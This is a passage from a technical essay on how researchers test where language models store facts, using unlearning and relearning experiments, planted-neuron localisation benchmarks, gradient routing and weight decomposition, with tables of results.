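Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test it by retraining. They take a set of unrelated facts, unlearn all of them, and split them into a training set T and a test set V. They then fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. Since the facts in T give no information about those in V, any answers the model recovers must still have been in its weights after unlearning. Retraining on T only undoes whatever kept the model from using them.

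In their experiments, mostly on Llama 3 8B, T had 628 multiple-choice questions and V had 157. They tried three unlearning methods. One trains the model away from the facts while preserving its other knowledge, one scrambles its activations on the targeted material, and one trains it on wrong answers. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

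For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. The rate overstates recovery a little because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 90%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 28%.

The result differed for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35% for two of the methods, but again high for the scrambling method. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so tests on newly taught facts may make removal look more thorough than it is. This concern also applies to benchmarks that plant facts in known weights.

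As a control, a model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. This was close to chance, which confirmed that learning some birthdays doesn't help a model guess others.

One of their stress tests bears directly on where facts are stored. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and made the model forget some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. The second half had not changed during the teaching, although the model's behaviour alone could suggest that it had held the forgotten birthdays. After retraining on T, accuracy returned to 83%.

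Later studies used the test widely and exposed some weaknesses. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data could restore almost all the lost performance, and that rephrasing a question or adding five examples to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. *BLUR* (2025) tested retraining systematically, using data that omit the answers and vary in how closely they relate to the forgotten material.

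Recovery can also mislead. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy on held-out questions even though each question was about a different person. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the format. The test therefore needs a control model that never learned the facts, but such a model seldom exists for facts learned in pretraining.

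Retraining does not always bring facts back. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had unlearned five topics relearned two of them. On the other three, it answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends matching methods on accuracy before retraining and then comparing their accuracy on held-out facts. The gain in accuracy from retraining is hard to interpret on its own when methods start at different accuracies.

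Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T may not uncover the facts in V even though they are still there.

To test the claim that layer L stores certain facts, one can adapt this method by ablating L, keeping it ablated, and retraining the remaining layers on some of the lost facts. If the model also recovers the lost facts left out of retraining, the remaining weights held enough information to produce them, and L was at most one of several places that stored them. If the model doesn't recover those facts, but does recover left-out facts after equal-sized ablations elsewhere, the claim gains support.

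### How much a successful removal is worth

In GLM, a mixture-of-experts model, removing the experts picked for a question broke the answer 48.0% of the time, and removing experts picked for a different question broke it 7.3% of the time. Suppose these are the rates at which removal breaks answers that do and don't depend on the removed experts. The likelihood ratio is then 6.6, so a broken answer raises a 25% prior that the answer depends on those experts to 69%. A successful edit in GPT-J would barely have changed that prior.

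Removing the weights at L gives stronger evidence that they store the fact if the model loses the fact however the question is worded, keeps other facts about the same subject, is harmed more than by equal-sized ablations of other active weights, and has difficulty relearning the fact. If the removal has no effect even when later layers are prevented from compensating, that is strong evidence that L is not the only store, but weaker evidence that L doesn't hold one of several copies.

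Removal tests can show that a model needs certain weights to recall a fact, but not that those weights contain a key–value pair. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a last-layer MLP that, on 160 factual prompts, mostly amplified candidates that attention had already assembled. A model could need such a layer to output "Paris" even if nothing in the layer links Paris to the Eiffel Tower.

Removing a smaller piece does not solve this problem. Setting $v = 0$ in the formula for a rank-one update gives

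$$W' = W - \frac{W k\, b^\top}{b^\top k}$$

which makes the layer return nothing for the tower's key. Like the edit, this deletion is possible for any $W$, whether the layer's output for the tower came from a separate entry or from thousands of weights that also serve other subjects. It also deletes everything the layer supplies about the tower, not just its city. If the answer disappears, the layer's output for the tower mattered, but how the weights produce that output remains open.

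## Planting facts in known places and reading facts from weights

Nobody knows where GPT-2 XL stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so when an edit, a trace and an ablation point to different layers, researchers have no known answer to check them against. Boglioni and colleagues point out that if a researcher treated the neurons identified by one method as the true location, scoring a second method against them would only measure how far the two methods agree. One way around this is to teach a model something new while letting only chosen weights change, so that the location is known in advance. Another is to work out from the weights themselves what the model will answer.

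### Hiding a sentence in random neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used models with training data from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became widely known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the columns of the MLP output matrices across all layers, and trained only those columns until the copy could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. Each column corresponds to one neuron, so the planted location is a set of neurons.

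They then ran five localisation methods on each copy:

- Activations ranks a neuron by its activation times the length of its column.
- Integrated gradients is the method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.
- Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and ranks neurons by how much the loss on the sentence rises.
- Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by a number $m_i$ and trains these numbers to keep the sentence while shrinking as many of them as possible.
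- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes each $m_i$ close to 0 or 1.

Slimming minimises

$$\ell(x; m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the sentence $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the pressure to do without neurons. The table shows each method's recall, the percentage of planted neurons it found, when the experimenters planted 0.1% of the neurons and the method could name 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
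|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every method did far better than chance, but even the best missed about half of the planted neurons. Chang and colleagues think Slimming and Hard Concrete do best because they mask many neurons together, while the others score each neuron separately.

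These scores give a likelihood ratio of about 160 for integrated gradients in GPT-2 XL, which flagged 13.8% of the planted neurons and about 0.09% of the others. The ratio for a successful edit in GPT-J was about 1.03. Even so, 86% of the neurons that integrated gradients flagged were wrong, because only one neuron in a thousand was planted.

The test provides little evidence about whether the methods can find the right layers, however. The planted neurons were spread at random over all the layers, and each method had to select the same share of neurons in every layer, so the selection rule already reflected how the planted neurons were distributed. Recall fell when the methods could select any number of neurons from each layer.

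Planting also bears on the storage claim, apart from the five methods, because it is itself an edit. In GPT-2 XL it changed only about 300 of 307,200 columns, chosen at random. Those columns learned their sentence because the training allowed nothing else to change. Before the training, the model had not stored the sentence there or anywhere else.

### Deleting passages that the model memorised in training

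Planted sentences may differ from naturally learned ones, so Chang and colleagues ran a second benchmark on passages that the models had memorised in pretraining. They collected 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, software licences and postal addresses. For each passage, they switched off the neurons that a method picked, then measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still got right and how much worse it recalled the other memorised passages.

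In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons picked by Hard Concrete cut accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 points and on the other passages by 14.7 points. The drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points for neurons picked by integrated gradients, and 0.2 points on both for random neurons. The methods ranked in much the same order as in the planting test, which suggests that the test measures something relevant to natural memories.

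Switching off the neurons for one postal address often hurt other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected each other in the same way. Chang and colleagues say the method may fail to isolate a passage's own neurons, or the model may use shared neurons for related passages.

In GPT-2 XL, they also compared switching off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers, about 300 in all, with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading the removals erased the target passage more effectively than using any single layer except one near the bottom, where the removals damaged every passage. This is evidence that storage is spread over layers in a model of 1.5 billion weights. But the passages were 48 tokens long, and different tokens may depend on different layers, so a fact triple may depend on fewer layers.

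### Training that confines knowledge to chosen weights

Researchers can also control where a model learns something during ordinary training. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a change in that weight would affect the loss. For an MLP layer's output matrix,

$$\text{gradient of } W = \delta\, k^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient at the layer's output and $k$ is the hidden activation. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces masks, usually zeros and ones, that depend on the text the model is reading. At a masked point the activation passes forward unchanged, but no gradient flows back through it. One could thus let texts about the Eiffel Tower train only layer 12.

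*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies two drawbacks of masking activations in this way. The mask changes the gradients of all weights that receive gradients through the masked point, and it doesn't stop updates to the output matrices. The second drawback follows from the formula, because a mask at $k$ stops gradients from reaching the input matrix but leaves $\delta k^\top$ unchanged, so $W$ can keep learning the fact.

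*Beyond Data Filtering* masks the gradients of the weights instead. When the model trains on a text with the targeted knowledge, only the chosen weights can change. On other texts, the method sets the chosen weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the network learns to predict without them. After training, the researchers set the chosen weights to zero permanently to remove the knowledge. Success on such a model shows that training can confine knowledge to chosen weights, but it supports neither account of how ordinary models store facts, because the researchers chose the location.

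Boglioni and colleagues used a related method at a larger scale, in models of 1 and 7 billion weights. They continued pretraining the models on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about those people. They divided 1,200 people into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's random 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

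When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model learned the details to a usable degree, so capacity limits how small a planted location can be. The kind of location mattered much less. In preliminary tests, whole attention heads and neurons did no better than individual weights scattered at random through the network. The planted weights were also hard to identify afterwards. A classifier used to find them scored 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing.

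Boglioni and colleagues then made the models forget some of the details and checked which weights had changed. Their localisation score is the probability that a random planted weight shows more of the relevant change than a random other weight, so 0.5 is chance level. For each method, they used whichever of several measures of change gave the best score. The table shows the results when the smaller model had to forget driver's licence numbers and keep details of another kind.

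| Method | Tokens right, numbers to forget | Tokens right, details to keep | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 64.9% | 81.7% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 0.9% | 100% | 0.516 |
| Training confined to the planted weights | 0.1% | 100% | 0.914 |

AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, changed the output matrices of layers 4 to 8 and worked poorly. MemFlex and SimNPO removed nearly all the licence numbers, but their changes were almost no more concentrated in the weights that held the numbers than in other weights. Someone who looked only at the edited models' outputs would have concluded that both methods had found where the numbers were stored.

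MemFlex and SimNPO had side effects. MemFlex lowered the probability of the retained answers to 22.5%, and SimNPO lowered the model's score on a test of easy science questions by 16 points. A later relearning attack could reveal that a method had changed the wrong place, as it did for e-mail addresses. But SimNPO resisted the attack on licence and phone numbers as well as the confined method did.

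### Planting at one layer and editing at another

A planted fact allows a direct test of step 4, the assumption that an edit at a layer can work only if the model was already using a key–value pair there. The design for one fact, to be repeated for a few hundred, is as follows:

1. Invent a landmark, the Orrin Tower, and check that the model can't say where it is.
2. Save the weights. Teach the model that the tower is in Oslo while changing only the MLP weights of layer 6.
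3. Put the saved weights back at layer 6 and check that "Oslo" disappears. Then restore the trained weights.
4. Use ROME at layer 18 to change the answer to "Lima", and check rewordings and neighbouring landmarks.
5. Repeat the edit at layer 6 and at every other layer, starting from the same planted model each time.
6. With the edit at layer 18 still in place, put the saved weights back at layer 6 and ask again.

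Layer 18 has exactly the weights it had before the model learned about the tower, so it can't hold the fact. If edits there succeed, step 4 is false in this model. The final step checks how the edit worked. If the edited model still answers "Lima" once the planted fact is gone, the edit didn't work by changing the old entry.

The experiment also measures the likelihood ratio, which takes guesswork to estimate for natural facts. If 190 of 200 edits at layer 18 succeed, the ratio is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, even if every edit at layer 6 succeeds. If only 10 of 200 succeed at layer 18, the ratio could be as high as 20, and editing would be a useful way to locate facts. The algebra of rank-one updates predicts a high success rate, as in the first case, at any layer that receives a distinct key and has enough attention after it.

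Two experiments described earlier come close. Deeb and Roger suppressed birthdays by changing layers that had not learned them, and Lee and colleagues suppressed planted facts by changing MLP columns that had not learned them. But both trained many weights to suppress an answer, while the storage claim rests on a rank-one update that installs a new answer in a single layer. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiment, the forgetting methods could change the weights where the facts were planted along with the rest, so it doesn't separate where a fact is stored from where it is edited.

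Planted facts are artificial, which matters for estimating how often edits succeed at the wrong layer in GPT-2 XL. It matters less for step 4 as stated, because one clear counterexample refutes a claim about what an update *can* do. A defender would have to weaken step 4 to a claim about what usually happens in naturally trained models, and would then need evidence for it.

### Predicting answers from the weights

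Reading a fact from the weights is a stricter test of where it is stored than any intervention, because the experimenter adds nothing to the model. Nobody can read "Paris" from a layer that doesn't store it, even if an editor could write "Rome" there. A reading succeeds if it predicts the model's answers from the weights alone, including answers about subjects not used to develop the method.

In the toy model, one would compute the tower's key $k$ from the embeddings and the lower layers, multiply it by $W$ at layer 12 and convert the result into scores for cities. Paris would get 12 points. The same calculation at layer 18 would give Paris no points, even though an edit there works. If six layers shared the fact, each would give Paris 2 points, and only their sum would reliably predict the answer. But $Wk$ is just the layer's normal output for the tower. To read a key–value term, one would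 also have to find the part of $W$ that produces this output and show that it has little effect on the output for other subjects.

An account with one adjustable number per subject could reproduce any set of answers, so testing on held-out subjects is essential. In a pure lookup, knowing a thousand athletes' sports doesn't help predict the next athlete's, so a reading of the weights can predict it only by extracting it from them. But names give hints, because both names and popular sports vary by country. A rule based on names could therefore beat chance on new athletes without reading any stored fact, so the right baseline is the best guess from the name alone.

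In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They wanted to understand facts held in superposition, where a network represents more things than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. They isolated a stack of five MLP layers from a pretrained model. The stack turned the summed vectors for the tokens of a name into a representation from which the sport could be read linearly. This gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

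They had reduced the lookup to five layers that they could run separately. They then tried to explain how the neurons in those layers carry it out. By their own account they mostly failed, though they ruled out some simple hypotheses. The five-layer result is good evidence that MLP layers can do the lookup, but it doesn't show whether a fact is stored in one layer or spread over several, because the five layers together would work in either case.

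### Several memories that add up

Theory gives a reason why behaviour alone can't settle the location. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats the weights of attention as associative memories as well as those of the MLP layers. Take a toy transformer in which the last token reads the subject's vector $e$ through an attention matrix $M$ and also through an MLP layer, simplified here to a matrix $N$. The scores for the cities are

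$$Me + Ne = (M + N)\,e$$

Every division of the facts between $M$ and $N$ gives the same answers. The facts could be entirely in attention, entirely in the MLP layer, or split, with a third of each fact in one and two thirds in the other. Edits to either matrix would work equally well. Reading the weights could distinguish these cases because it measures $M$ and $N$ separately.

The paper also cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the number of synthetic facts a transformer could memorise grew almost in proportion to its number of weights. A model that kept all its facts in one layer would leave most of that capacity unused. This suggests that a large model spreads its facts over many layers, but each individual fact could still be stored in a single layer.

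Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that when trained language models complete prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", several independent mechanisms of different kinds add to the score of the right answer. Suppose that one mechanism raises the scores of everything connected with the Colosseum, such as Rome, gladiators and Italy, while another raises the scores of all countries. Only "Italy" gets both. The second mechanism contains no information about the Colosseum, so removing it would make the model miss the answer without removing the fact. The result is evidence that recall is spread over several components, but a component can contribute to recall without storing anything about the subject.

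### Splitting the weights into parts

The key–value formula fits any split of a matrix into rank-one pieces. Parameter decomposition adds conditions that favour some splits over others. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, r_c^\top$$

where the row $r_c^\top$ determines which inputs a piece responds to, and the column $u_c$ determines what it adds. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A training procedure searches for pieces that meet four conditions:

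- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the model's output almost unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The procedure enforces the third condition by searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Earlier versions tried random combinations.

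These conditions favour one side in the dispute between Makelov and Wu and their colleagues over layers whose parts cancel. In the two-neuron example, $W = (0 \;\; 1)$ and the tower's activation is $(-1, 0)$, so the output is 0. One could split $W$ into $\tfrac12(1 \;\; 1)$ and $\tfrac12(-1 \;\; 1)$, which contribute $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ for the tower. Removing either piece alone changes the output, and removing the first pushes the answer towards Rome, so both count as necessary on this input. If $W$ stays whole, removing it changes nothing, so no piece is necessary. The procedure therefore favours keeping $W$ whole, in which case the layer contributes nothing for the tower. This preference comes from the conditions and not from a discovery about the network, but it is reasonable.

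In these terms, we can check the storage claim. It holds if $W$ at layer L contains a piece that responds to the Eiffel Tower, pushes the output towards "Paris", and is necessary for questions about the tower's city but not for most other text. If the model needs several such pieces in different layers, the fact is spread across those layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues have so far applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. GPT-2 XL is about 22 times larger. They found pieces with recognisable roles, many of them spanning several attention heads. Their detailed case studies cover how the model matches possessive pronouns to a person's gender and how it closes brackets. These studies don't establish whether fact triples have their own pieces, so they support neither account of factual storage.

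They also edited the model by hand, using what they had learned about the pieces to change how it predicts emotions. Such an edit is better evidence than one from ROME. If a researcher bases the change on a wrong account of the weights, the edit should usually produce the wrong behaviour, whereas ROME's search adjusts its vector until the behaviour is right.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) scales a related method up to Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The method narrows the possible ways to split the weights by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. The paper uses it to recover mechanisms behind the name task from the patching experiments, and to trace how the weights transform meanings. The name task needs no stored facts, since the answer is in the prompt. A related approach trains a model with most of its weights fixed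 at zero. This leaves fewer connections to read, but the findings may not hold for ordinary models.

Planted facts could test how well a decomposition method finds stored facts. Researchers could teach a model the cities of two hundred invented landmarks by changing the weights in layer 6, then decompose every layer without using the planted location. A sound method should find pieces of layer 6 that respond to the landmarks and push the output towards their cities. It should find no such pieces in layer 18, even if an edit there works.
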